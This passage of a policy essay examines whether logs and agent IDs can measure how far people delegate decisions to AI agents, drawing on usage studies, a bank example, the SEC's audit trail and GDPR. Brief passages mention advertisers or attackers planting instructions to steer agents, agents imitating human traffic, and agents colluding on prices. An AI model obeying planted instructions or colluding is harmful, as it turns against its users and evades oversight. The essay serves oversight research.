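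When Stein and colleagues wrote in 2024, governments and the public had little information about how different industries used AI. The US Census Bureau surveyed businesses, and the British and American AI safety institutes had voluntary agreements to test leading models before release. Stein and colleagues suggested extending those agreements to models already in use. In October 2026 the Australian inquiry still had to rely on OpenAI and Anthropic each searching its own records and telling the committee what it had found.

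## What totals of agent activity show about delegation

The number of actions AI agents take doesn't by itself show how far people have handed over their decisions, because a single action may decide nothing or decide thousands of loan applications. Premise 4 requires the total to show this, but even a complete count, combining the records of every deployer and service provider without duplicates, would not be enough.

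In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues asked for information on the extent of reliance on agents, by which they meant more than heavy use. They worried that a company might be unable to stop an agent without causing failures elsewhere or falling behind its competitors, and that its staff might lack the expertise to notice a malfunction. Two companies with identical logs could therefore rely on agents to very different degrees, if only one of them could quickly return the work to people.

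*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, leaves diffuse impacts aside. It describes a hypothetical company where agents do or assist with employees' work, including research and legal tasks. Managers can review the agents' work, at least one person is accountable for each agent, and the company can undo certain mistakes. All of this could work perfectly without anyone learning what share of the company's decisions its agents make. The same tools might help measure that share, but someone has to define it first.

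### Quantities worth tracking

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) list things to measure and argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on human labour and thought. If AI systems replace that labour and thought, people could lose influence over society even though each system does what its owner asks. Ordinary statistics might not reveal the change. In one of their scenarios, the economy grows quickly while people direct a shrinking part of it.

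The table takes the main quantities on their list and considers what agent IDs and activity logs could contribute to each.

| Quantity | What IDs and logs could supply | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | The amount of work agents did in each industry | The value of that work |
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Agents' recommendations and actions | Decisions people made without agents; a rule for "major" and "mainly" |
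| Unsupervised AI spending | Agents' payments, and whether a person approved each one | Payments by agents without IDs; approvals outside the system |
| Wealth in AI-heavy and human-centric industries | A ranking of industries by agent use | Income and ownership, which tax and company records contain |
| Share of widely consumed content that people or AI created | Content with an agent's label | Unlabelled content; audience figures |
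| Prevalence and depth of relationships between people and AI | Hours of conversation | What the relationship means to the person |
| Role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and security | Agents' actions on government systems | Informal use; secret records |
| Complexity of legislation | Nothing | Nothing, since the laws themselves are public |

These tools are best suited to measuring unsupervised spending, because every payment has an amount and leaves a record. If a company's agents spend £2 million in a month and its staff approve payments worth £1.5 million, the unsupervised part is £500,000. Someone must still decide what counts as supervision. A manager who approved the whole £2 million budget in advance, but no individual payments, could claim that all the spending was supervised.

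The AI share of GDP is much harder to measure. Suppose a law firm charges £1,000 for a contract that an agent drafted in four minutes and a solicitor then checked for an hour. The agent did about 6 per cent of the work measured by time, and nearly all of it measured by words written. If the firm paid the deployer £2 for the draft, the agent's share of the price was 0.2 per cent. A statistician could calculate all three figures from a perfect log but could not use it to choose between them.

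### What existing studies count

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closest to measuring delegation directly. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers who build on its models. A tool call is an agent's request to use a tool, for example to run code or send a message. Anthropic also studied its own coding agent, Claude Code, whose sessions it can follow from start to finish. It used its model Claude to classify the data because privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the records.

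Claude classified 80 per cent of the sampled calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent as having a human in the loop in some way. It classified 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000 calls, as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes found a human where there was none. But it also says it cannot see whether a customer's staff review an agent's work afterwards, and such reviews would raise the true figure. Because the errors could run in either direction, 73 per cent is better read as a rough estimate than as an upper bound. Anthropic also could not always tell whether an agent's action, such as ordering a trade, was real or part of a test.

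The comparisons within the study are more informative than the overall averages. A human was involved in 87 per cent of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67 per cent for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some of this increase may come from users who took a while to change the settings.

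A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reports that users average 20 hours a week with the tool. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) uses similar data from Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent. It finds that adoption has been rapid but uneven, and varies by job role. Some of its data comes from OpenAI's own staff, who have no limits on how much AI they use and so may be a better guide to future use than to present use elsewhere. Each company sees only its own customers. If a firm moved all its work from Claude Code to Codex, Anthropic would record a decline in delegation and OpenAI an increase.

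*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) avoids dependence on a single provider by counting tools that any agent can install. The study, from the UK's AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools that developers published for the Model Context Protocol between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted them into tools that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Human checkers agreed with 81 per cent of its labels. Over the 16 months, the third group's share of downloads rose from 27 to 65 per cent.

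This is good evidence that developers increasingly equip agents to act, but weaker evidence that agents are acting more. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers that offered the tools, and a download shows that someone installed a server, not that an agent used it. The study counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. A server with one tool for reading files and nine for changing them would add nine "uses" of action tools per installation, even if the agent only read files. The data also exclude private tools.

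The unit of measurement can greatly affect how concentrated agent use appears to be among programmers. Stein compares the results with those of earlier studies by estimating the share of activity that belonged to computing and mathematical occupations. It was 30 per cent of queries to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, and 52 per cent of use among Anthropic's business and developer customers. It was 58 per cent of the text that models processed on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and 92 per cent of downloads of public agent tools. These services have different customers, so the unit doesn't explain the whole gap, but a newspaper could report any of the four figures as programmers' share of agent use.

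*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead documents what products allow. It uses public documents and correspondence with developers to record 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents. One is the agent's level of autonomy, from 1, where the user directs the work, to 5, where the user only observes. Browser agents mostly operated at levels 4 and 5. Some business products had a low level while an employee designed the agent and a much higher one once it was running. HubSpot's agents, for example, require approval for actions by default, but a database change can also trigger them to work in the background without approval.

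The index gives no usage figures for any product. It also excludes agents that companies keep for internal use and agents for a single field such as law, so a specialised hiring agent would not appear. Even customers may not know how much they use an agent, since Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 products offered no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a limit.

### A million enquiries and one credit policy

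All these studies count calls, sessions, tools or products rather than decisions. This difference matters most when a single action sets a rule for many cases.

Suppose a bank uses two agents. The enquiry agent answers customers' questions about their balances and makes a million calls a month to the bank's database. The policy agent reviews the bank's losses once a quarter and sets the minimum credit score for a loan. In January it raises the minimum from 620 to 640 with one call. The bank's ordinary software applies the new minimum to 40,000 applications and rejects 2,000 people it would have accepted in December.

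An agent log would record the policy change as one line among millions. The 2,000 extra rejections would not appear in it, because the program that issued them is conventional and has no agent ID. If the bank switched off its enquiry agent, the bank's recorded agent activity would fall by more than 99.9 per cent, although an agent would still control its lending policy.

A large sample would probably miss the policy agent too. Anthropic's software protects customers' privacy by leaving out groups of actions that involve too few customers, so a task that only a few banks delegate would not appear in its results.

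Statisticians could give more weight to important actions. Stein estimates a tool's stakes from a US survey in which workers rate how their decisions affect other people, or their employer's reputation and finances. Each tool gets the score of the occupation it supports. The scores separate finance from website design, but they describe the occupation rather than the action. Most of the medical tools in the study, for example, did supporting work such as processing images, and did not authorise prescriptions. In the bank, the enquiry agent and the policy agent might well receive the same score, since both support financial work.

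Another option is to measure what an agent has the power to do. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that runs an agent, without running it. An inspector who read the policy agent's code could see that the agent can change the minimum score and whether a person has to confirm the change. Delegation tokens would provide similar information for agents whose permissions they list. These methods could find powerful agents that rarely act, which a count of actions misses. But they measure the most an agent could decide, so they would overstate delegation at a bank whose managers always set the minimum themselves.

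Fewer approvals do not necessarily mean less control either. Experienced Claude Code users approved fewer actions in advance but interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had changed how they supervise the agent, and that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. This is plausible for software, where a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. The same approval rate could therefore mean much less human control in lending than in programming. Anthropic warns that the pattern may not carry over to fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it.

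Better technology can also change activity without changing delegation. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code (the top 0.1 per cent) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Harder tasks would lengthen these stretches, while faster models and several sub-agents working at once would shorten them. If a new model did the same work in half the time, this measure would fall even though users had delegated just as much.

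### No count of human decisions

Calculating the share of decisions people have handed over to agents requires knowing the total number of decisions. Suppose agents make 1,000 purchases for a town's residents this year and 2,000 next year. If the town's total stays at 10,000 purchases, the agents' share rises from 10 to 20 per cent. If the total also doubles, the share stays at 10 per cent, even though the agents' logs would be the same in both cases.

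Payment companies record purchases whether a person or an agent makes them, so the total is available. Stein suggests that financial regulators track agents' share of all transactions, how concentrated agents' actions are in particular markets or periods, and how correlated those actions are. The public tools built for agents already give some early warning. The number of servers with tools for making payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. That growth shows interest in payments by agents, but only the payment companies could show what share of payments agents make.

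GitHub, a website where programmers store code, keeps a history of changes by both people and agents. According to Anthropic's later study, the share of GitHub projects with activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. This is a share of a known total, but it measures how widely agents have spread across projects rather than how much of the code they write.

Most decisions people make are not logged the way an agent's are. When a manager considers changing supplier and decides against it, she creates no record. If she then gives the task to an agent that reviews the supplier every week, the log gains 52 decisions a year. In the records, agents would appear to make all of the company's decisions about suppliers, even in a year when the manager thought about the question every day.

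Agents also make decisions that nobody made before. A household that never compared electricity tariffs might now have an agent that does so every month. The agent makes twelve decisions a year, but the household has lost no control it used to exercise and may have gained some. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between AI that extends people's abilities and AI that displaces their influence as an open research question. A log cannot separate the two because it does not record what the person did before using the agent. Researchers would have to follow the same households over time, starting before they delegate.

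### When coverage changes

The recorded total equals true activity multiplied by coverage, so a change in either one changes the total. Suppose agents carry out 1,000 tasks in the first year and identifiers capture 20 per cent of them, so the record shows 200. In the second year, agents carry out 2,000 tasks and coverage rises to 60 per cent. The record now shows 1,200 tasks, a sixfold rise, although true activity has only doubled.

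Recorded activity can also fall while delegation grows. If true activity doubled in a year while coverage fell from 60 to 20 per cent, perhaps because many people had begun to run agents on their own computers, the recorded total would fall by a third, from 600 to 400.

While few agents identify themselves, the share of agent activity that gets recorded is likely to jump at times. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 products they studied published stable details that websites could use to recognise them, and that six imitated ordinary human traffic. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. If a popular browser agent started signing its requests too, shops would recognise thousands of orders as coming from an agent, when similar orders had looked human the day before.

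Averages can mislead for a similar reason when new users arrive. Suppose experienced users run 1,000 sessions a day with an agent and skip manual approval in 40 per cent of them. Newcomers then add another 1,000 sessions a day and skip approval in 20 per cent. The average falls from 40 to 30 per cent, which looks like greater caution, but the number of sessions without approval rises from 400 to 600 a day. A similar influx of new users may explain why Anthropic found that the typical stretch of uninterrupted work stayed at around 45 seconds while the longest stretches grew. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026 alone.

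A statistician who knows the coverage, meaning the share of tasks that were recorded, can divide the recorded total by it to get the real total. In practice, though, the coverage is an estimate. If she knows only that it was between 15 and 25 per cent in the first year and between 50 and 70 per cent in the second, then the 200 tasks recorded in the first year represent between 800 and 1,333 real ones, and the 1,200 recorded in the second represent between 1,714 and 2,400. Activity might have grown by less than a third, or it might have tripled. She could safely report that it had grown, but not that growth was speeding up.

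A regulator could measure coverage more directly by sending its own agents to make test purchases. If it placed 500 orders through a mix of agent products, including some that imitate people, and the shops recognised 300 as coming from agents, coverage would be about 60 per cent. The mix would have to match what shoppers use, which only a survey could establish. Repeating the test each year with the same shops would at least show when a rise in recorded purchases came from better recognition.

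### Starting from the outcomes

Much of the difficulty comes from using counts of what agents do to infer what people have given up. In some sectors, an auditor could instead take a random sample of outcomes and find out who or what decided each one.

In the bank's case, the auditor would draw 500 loan applications from the bank's files and trace each decision to its source. If ordinary software sent a rejection to an applicant with a score of 630, the auditor would trace it to the minimum score that the policy agent set. The policy change would count once for each applicant it affected in the sample. The files also include applications that people decided, which supplies the missing total, and the sample doesn't depend on which agents present an ID. If agents had decided 30 per cent of the sampled applications, the margin of error would be about four percentage points.

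The auditor would still need identifiers and logs to trace each decision. The method works only where an organisation keeps a file on every case, as most employers do for job applicants and insurers do for claims. The auditor would also need a rule for mixed cases, such as when a loan officer follows an agent's recommendation.

For those cases, the bank could record how often its staff approve or override the agent. Suppose they override 10 of 1,000 recommendations. The agent may be excellent, or the staff may hardly look at what they approve. To check, the bank could ask another officer to decide 200 of the same cases without seeing the recommendations. If she disagrees with the agent in 16 of them, or 8 per cent, the staff would probably have disagreed with it about 80 times in 1,000 had they judged the cases themselves. Two careful officers would also sometimes disagree with each other,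 so the bank should measure how often that happens before concluding that its staff approve too readily.

Samples of agent activity could also improve if companies sampled whole tasks instead of single calls. Suppose people give agents 100 restaurant bookings that take two calls each and one programming task that takes 200 calls. Programming then accounts for half of the calls but only one of the 101 tasks. Anthropic found that software engineering made up nearly half of its customers' tool calls, but it warns that its sample gives too much weight to work with many steps. It had no reliable way to group customers' calls into sessions, which agent IDs with links to sub-agents would provide.

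Large companies could still make each agent's activity look modest by spreading it across several deployers. US regulators already deal with this problem in futures markets. Chan and colleagues note that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information about traders above a certain size so that it can combine their activity across accounts and brokers. A similar threshold for agents would focus data collection on the principals who delegate most.

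### Which quantities become measurable

With these additions, premise 4 holds reasonably well in sectors that record every case. A government could estimate each year what share of loans, hires or insurance claims agents decide. It could also measure unsupervised spending by agents that identify themselves, and use test purchases to judge how much it was missing. These measurements wouldn't capture the full extent of society's reliance on agents, but they would cover some of the decisions that matter most to people.

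The share of major corporate decisions made by agents is a borderline case. Companies record board decisions but not how directors reached them, so the minutes don't show whether a director repeated an agent's advice or ignored it. Surveys can cover this gap. EY surveyed senior leaders, but its result is a share of respondents, which could include organisations where agents made one material decision or thousands. Asking each company what part an agent played in each of its five largest decisions of the past year would come closer to the share Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. Respondents would need a clear definition of an agent, because Stein finds that surveys often fail to separate the use of agents from the use of language models in general. Some respondents would also have reasons to exaggerate or hide their use.

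Economists cannot calculate AI's share of GDP until they agree on how to divide the value of work that people and AI systems do together. Better logs would not resolve that question. They also could not measure how much people's relationships with AI systems matter to them, although surveys could track changes in what people report.

Whether reliance is justified depends on how well agents perform compared with the people they replace, and the officer who decides cases independently would give the bank some evidence of this. It is harder to observe whether a company could manage without its agents, because it normally has no reason to switch them off. Outages at the companies that host models occasionally test this. In their 2024 proposal, Stein and colleagues include hosts' downtime among the data governments could request, to limit the damage as reliance grows. The same data could help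 to estimate reliance. If a host failed for three hours and a manufacturer's orders for parts fell by 40 per cent, a regulator would know that people had not taken over all of the agents' work. A short outage would not show whether they could do so for a month, and a company that switched to another host within minutes might wrongly appear able to manage without agents, because its agents would have kept working.

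## From seeing delegation to governing it

Suppose a country's statistics office reports that AI agents made 15 per cent of hiring decisions three years ago and make 55 per cent today. Premise 5 requires that someone who sees this figure can bring it down if it is too high. To do so, someone has to notice the trend, judge it excessive, and have both the authority to act and an effective way to reduce the share.

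Identifiers and logs help most with noticing problems, but people can have the data and still miss what it means, as some of OpenAI's staff did before the attack on Hugging Face.

It is harder to judge whether 55 per cent is excessive, because no law or custom sets a normal share. An employers' association and a trade union could accept the figure and still disagree, the association pointing to faster hiring and the union to applicants who never speak to a person. The total does not show whether agents choose worse than recruiters do, whether employers could go back to recruiters, or whether most of the agents run on the same model, and the two sides would need to know all of this to settle the matter.

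Authority is often divided among regulators. An equality body can act against discrimination and a competition authority can act against a dominant supplier, but neither necessarily has power over the share of hiring that agents do. Chan and colleagues add that one agent may provide services that different agencies regulate, such as financial and legal advice. Each agency could then find the agent's work acceptable in its own field while nobody was responsible for the agent's work as a whole.

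### Levers on one agent and levers on a total

Identifiers give companies and regulators several ways to intervene. Most of them act on one agent at a time.

| Lever | Who would use it | What it acts on | How delegation could still grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or slow requests | Service provider | One agent, or all agents at that service | Agents use other services |
| Shut an agent down | Deployer, perhaps at a regulator's request | One agent and any sub-agents linked to it | The user starts another agent |
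| Revoke a credential | Principal, identity provider or registrar | One agent and its sub-agents, or every agent of a deployer that loses its own credential | Users change deployer |
| Cap usage | Deployer or service provider | One agent or one user | More people use agents |
| Require human approval for a class of actions | Regulator or service provider | Every action in the class | People approve without reading |
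| Pause agents when their combined activity crosses a threshold | Service provider or regulator | A total, for a short time | Activity resumes after the pause |
| Limit agents' share of decisions in a sector | Regulator or legislature | A total | Agents take over decisions in other sectors |

Chan and colleagues give a reason to pause many agents together. A single agent that moves money quickly between investments may do no harm, but if vast numbers do the same, they could crash a market. Monitoring software could use agent IDs to track the group and raise an alarm when its combined activity passes a set level.

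A cap on each agent's purchases doesn't limit total purchases, because the number of agents can grow. If every agent may make 50 purchases a day, 1,000 agents can make 50,000 and 2,000 agents can make 100,000. To cap purchases across a sector, someone would have to keep a running count from all deployers.

A limit on shares is easier to enforce. If no lender lets agents decide more than half of its loan applications, agents cannot decide more than half of the sector's applications, whatever the lenders' sizes. A regulator could check each lender separately by tracing a sample of its decisions, without joining any records.

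A rule requiring human approval restrains delegation only if people spend time on each case, which a manager who approves 10,000 orders in an hour cannot do. Suppose employers use agents to reject a million applicants a month, and a new rule requires a person to approve each rejection. At three minutes per case, the work would take 50,000 hours a month, or about 333 full-time staff working 150 hours each. At three seconds per case, six people could do it.

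A regulator's strongest powers become harder to use as delegation grows. If a regulator revoked a large deployer's credential, all of the deployer's agents would lose access to services that check credentials. While agents make 15 per cent of hires, this would be a minor nuisance, but there would also be less evidence that anything was wrong. At 55 per cent, many employers may have dismissed their recruiters, and the regulator would hesitate to stop so much hiring at once.

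### Adding up a large trader's accounts

Financial regulators already use identifiers to find totals that no single company can see. In US futures markets, brokers and clearing firms report daily on customers who hold more than a set number of contracts. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) combines a trader's accounts by finding out who owns and controls each one. If a trader holds 3,000 wheat contracts at each of three brokers, the CFTC sees 9,000. For some commodities, it also limits the combined number of contracts a trader may hold. These totals and limits apply to individual traders, not to the market as a whole.

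The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, has a similar rule for large traders. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), these are traders whose transactions reach two million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a calendar month. Each must register with the SEC, which issues it an identification number, and must give that number to every broker it uses.

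Suppose an investment fund trades $8 million of shares through each of three brokers in one day. No broker can tell from its own records that the fund is a large trader, but the fund knows it has traded $24 million and must register. The SEC can then ask all three brokers for the trades under the fund's number and add them up. The fund cannot avoid the rule by trading through companies it controls, because their trades count too. If the fund fails to register, a broker that has reason to know it is a large trader must treat it as one.

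A comparable rule for agents could require any company whose agents spend more than a certain amount to register and give the same identifying number to all its deployers. However, the rule could miss cumulative delegation, which may come from many small users who each spend less than the threshold.

### The flash crash and the Consolidated Audit Trail

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share indices temporarily lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. Chan and colleagues cite that day's feedback loops between automated trading programs as an example of how agents could destabilise one another.

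Regulators had many records but no single account of trading across all the exchanges. One system showed completed trades but not the orders that traders had changed or cancelled. Others covered only particular markets. To merge the records, regulators had to convert different formats, and they might be unable to match two sets accurately if the sets had no field in common. On 26 May, twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed a single record, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT).

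The CAT follows an order from start to finish. Suppose a customer orders 1,000 shares. Her broker passes the order to a second broker, which sends 600 to one exchange and 400 to another. The first exchange fills its 600, and the second broker cancels the other 400. Each broker and exchange reports its own steps under its own order number. A central system links these numbers in a "daisy chain" and gives the whole sequence one identifier, so the same shares aren't counted twice, as they would be if the reports were added up. Another code stands for the customer, so regulators can follow her trades across brokers without seeing her name.

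It took fourteen years to build. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the detailed plan in 2016, and the exchanges declared the system complete on 15 July 2024.

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) has cost far more than the SEC forecast. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year and process about 14.6 trillion records. In 2024 it received 154 trillion, more than ten times as many, and the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Savings reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate. Recording agent activity could also cost more than forecast, especially if companies log every page request as well as every purchase.

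The CAT's planners wanted it to hold social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. The SEC dropped that requirement in 2020. In 2025 it dropped names, addresses and birth years for Americans, and in January 2026 it allowed the operators to delete the customer details they already held. Regulators who need a name must now request it from a broker. Conservative critics had called the collection invasive, and opponents also sued over whether the SEC had the authority to order the system.

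Exchanges and brokers have also fought over who pays for the system. In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding arrangement. On 16 March, the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) replaced it with one that charges a third of the fees to the exchanges and their associations, a third to buyers' brokers and a third to sellers' brokers. A new legal challenge followed eight days later. SIFMA, a trade association for the securities industry, also complains of "insular decision making" in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. Brokers help pay for the system but have no vote on the committee that runs it.

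On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the CAT and pay for it with money from Congress. As the National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains, the SEC concluded that it still needs the CAT but that having 29 owners makes it difficult to run. Brokers and exchanges would keep reporting substantially the same information. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The proposal is milder than that of Project 2025, a conservative policy programme that called for abolishing the CAT.

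Regulators use the CAT mainly to investigate suspected misconduct, such as spoofing, in which a trader places orders and cancels them to mislead others. Spoofing can't be detected from the older trade records because they leave out cancelled orders. CNA reports that the SEC also cited CAT data in a case about an alleged $47 million front-running scheme (trading ahead of a client's order to profit from the price change it will cause). FINRA (2026), the industry-funded body that oversees brokers, told the SEC in June that the CAT serves an essential role in market oversight. FINRA has an interest in the system because its subsidiary operates it.

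These cases are more like tracing a gang of scammers than controlling an aggregate trend. Regulators can use the CAT to reconstruct events such as the flash crash, but in April 2026 the SEC was still asking the public whether it needed the CAT to make policy. The CAT is therefore good evidence that regulators can join records across companies, but much weaker evidence that they will use those records to control a trend.

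### Where the comparison fails

Markets are easier to measure than delegation. A share in a given company is the same product on every exchange and has a standard code, whereas a delegated decision has no standard unit. The bank's single change of credit policy showed how much one log entry can leave out.

Share orders normally pass through registered brokers, who must keep records and can lose their registration if they don't, but a person can run an agent at home without any such intermediary. The SEC had authority over brokers and exchanges long before the CAT existed, and could demand their books. No regulator has comparable authority over delegation in general. Even with these advantages, the SEC needed fourteen years for the CAT, so it would be unrealistic to expect a complete record of agent activity across an entire economy soon.

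The comparison works better for a single regulated sector. A loan is a reasonably well-defined product, banks need a licence, and supervisors can already inspect banks' files. If a supervisor found that agents made most lending decisions, it could ask banks to show that their staff were still able to take over. Premise 5 is therefore plausible for lending and insurance. It is weaker for hiring, where employers need no licence, and weakest for the economy as a whole.

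### Seeing the total without being able to change it

Chan and colleagues conceded that people harmed by agents may lack the power to intervene, citing *Seeing without knowing*, a 2018 article by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford on the limits of transparency as a way to hold algorithms to account. A rejected applicant who reads that agents make 55 per cent of hiring decisions learns something about her situation, but she still has no job and no say in how companies hire.

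Shareholders and voters are in a better position because they have some power over those they watch. Chan and colleagues point out that shareholders receive audits and reports on the managers who act for them, and can sometimes dismiss those managers. Voters can request government records before they vote. A right to have a person review her rejection would give the applicant power over her own case, but she would need a union, a court or a legislature to change the wider practice. Chan and colleagues therefore call for research on how to increase public influence over AI and on what policy tools governments could use.

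Companies have more power than applicants, but competition may stop them from using it. Suppose ten companies compete, and each can save £100,000 a year by letting an agent do its hiring. But each one that does reduces the number of experienced recruiters in the industry, which costs each of the ten companies £15,000 a year. A company therefore gains £85,000 by delegating, whatever the other nine do. If all ten delegate, however, each saves £100,000 and loses £150,000, which leaves it £50,000 worse off than if none had.

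Publishing the total would not change these incentives, and could speed up delegation, because a manager who learns that most rivals use agents may worry about falling behind. A binding limit would change the incentives, as would a charge of more than £85,000 on each company that delegates. Records would help to enforce a limit, since companies are more likely to respect one if they can trust that their rivals do too. An auditor could tell from the industry total that the limit had been broken, but would need each company's own figures to find out who broke it.

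All ten companies may also be delegating lawfully, which would leave nobody to prosecute.

One reply is that published totals can lead to new laws. Chan and colleagues see revising existing rules as one purpose of visibility. If agents found new ways to collude on prices, for example, regulators might need new rules and new powers to investigate. A legislature that knew only of isolated cases would have little reason to act, whereas a rise from 15 to 55 per cent would at least give it something to debate, even if it then decided to do nothing.

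Regulators also act on risks to a whole system without first finding a wrongdoer. In June 2010, about five weeks after the flash crash, the SEC approved automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares whose prices moved too sharply. The pauses applied to everyone, regardless of who had caused the movement, and required no knowledge of who was trading. They were in force fourteen years before the CAT was complete. A regulator can therefore sometimes respond to a dangerous outcome without counting the agents behind it.

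Bank regulation includes a response to a slower change, the growth of credit across an economy. Under international standards that regulators agreed in 2010, national authorities compare the ratio of credit to GDP with its long-term trend. When the ratio rises well above the trend, they can require banks to hold more capital, even if every loan was legal and sensible. They treat the comparison as a guide and can depart from it.

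A government could treat delegation in a similar way. If agents decided more than half of the hires in an industry, for instance, a regulator would have to test whether employers could still hire without them. Agreeing on the threshold in advance would reduce argument about when delegation had become excessive. Bank regulators can study many past crises that followed rapid credit growth, but there is no comparable history for AI agents. The first thresholds would therefore be partly guesswork, and it would be safer for them to trigger a review than a ban.

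## Privacy and the power of those who hold the records

A regulator that wants to know whether delegation has crossed a threshold needs records of what agents do, and those records also describe the people the agents work for. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that if agents take over a wide range of people's activities, information about the agents could amount to information about their users.

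A statistician could count the woman with three shopping agents as one person only by joining the records of all her transactions. Premise 3 requires this joining, but it is also what exposes her most, because anyone with the joined record knows roughly what she spends, where she is travelling and that her plans changed.

### Harms to the people behind agents

Services that compare the agent IDs they see can track users much as they do with cookies, and Chan and colleagues add that an agent that runs for a long time could reveal much about its user's preferences. Outsiders could also use the ID to influence the user. An advertiser that recognised a user's agent could show it text written to make it prefer a certain brand. This could affect the user more directly than a cookie, which helps a company choose which advert she sees, because the agent may buy the product itself. A political campaign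 could likewise try to shape what the agent tells her about an election.

Removing users' names from activity records would not necessarily protect their privacy, because the times and details of an agent's activities can be enough to identify its user. Few people take the 7.40 train from a particular village every Tuesday and collect the same prescription every month. A deployer may also keep a table that links agent IDs to user accounts, which an attacker could steal or a government could demand.

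Services might rank users by their agents' histories. Suppose a shop finds that agents active at night are more often involved in fraud, and blocks them. A nurse who works nights would lose access through no fault of her own. Chan and colleagues compare this to software for detecting toxic language, which can be biased against African American English.

Identity binding can also reduce anonymity. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues warn that this loss, or even the threat of it, could endanger people's safety, hinder whistleblowing and discourage new ideas. An employee might want an agent to compare her company's safety reports with the law and draft a message to a regulator. If she believes her employer could later trace the request to her, she may never make it, even if nobody would have looked. Attackers could use leaked records to identify agents that handle a lot of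 money, see which websites they visit most, and plant malicious instructions there.

Some of these harms can occur without new infrastructure. Deployers can already see what their agents send and receive, and shops already track customers through their accounts. The privacy objection is therefore much weaker against a shop that counts its own agent orders than against a scheme that links orders across shops.

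### What data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Chan and colleagues point out that it may apply to agent logs, for example when an agent can open files that contain personal details. Those details may concern other people. If the woman's agent searches her email for her shoe size, the deployer's log could contain messages from her friends.

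A deployer that replaces a person's name with a code it can still look up remains bound by the GDPR. But in September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. A statistics office might therefore be free to use records that the deployer must still protect. Each additional set of records the office linked to these would make identification easier, though, and could bring the data back under the GDPR.

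Under the GDPR, companies may collect personal data only for specific purposes, may take no more than those purposes need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. This conflicts with aggregate oversight, because it may be unclear in advance which records will reveal a problem. However, the GDPR has an exception that allows organisations with suitable safeguards to reuse data for statistics and store it longer. The results must be aggregates, and nobody may use them, or the data behind them, to make decisions about a particular person. A government could use this exception to estimate how many tenants let agents negotiate their rent, but not to pursue one of them.

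The GDPR protects only individuals' data, so it restricts records of a company's purchasing agents mainly where those records mention employees or other individuals. It also exempts people who process data for purely personal purposes, as someone running an agent at home might. The United States has no comparable general federal law.

### Restricting access

Chan and colleagues suggest limiting both how detailed the records are and how many of them each party can see. An organisation might receive only totals, individual records without names, or records with names. It might see every record, the results of approved searches, or only particular records that it gives a compelling reason to see. A police officer investigating scam calls could get a few named records if an independent adjudicator agreed, while a labour ministry could get totals for each industry.

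The ministry would then have to know what to ask for. It would find the biased hiring agent only if somebody thought to request results for the right groups of applicants, whereas a researcher with every record might notice the bias without looking for it.

Verifiable credentials can support selective disclosure, in which each party sees only the facts it needs. An agent's instructions may contain private information as well as signs that someone has tampered with the agent. The deployer could check the instructions and tell a shop only whether it found tampering. The shop would then have less to give an investigator later. Chan and colleagues also caution that it is hard to stop a recipient from passing on the information it sees.

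A trusted intermediary that holds users' names could also count how many people use agents. But anyone who broke into its database could expose all the names at once, and overseers would depend on the intermediary to answer their requests honestly and promptly.

In a data trust, users or their accountable representatives decide who may use the data and for what. Letting users withdraw their data gives them more control but makes the totals less reliable. If 30 per cent of users withdraw, and they delegate more than the average user, the records will lose more than 30 per cent of the activity.

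Anonymous proof that a real person is responsible for an agent would help a shop exclude agents that have no such person. The proofs would not show how many people are responsible for the agents, since a thousand agents could present valid proofs from the same person.

### What separate pseudonyms hide

South and colleagues suggested that each service know a user by a different pseudonym. If nobody can link the pseudonyms, statisticians can still count actions, but they cannot tell how many people were responsible or how concentrated the activity was.

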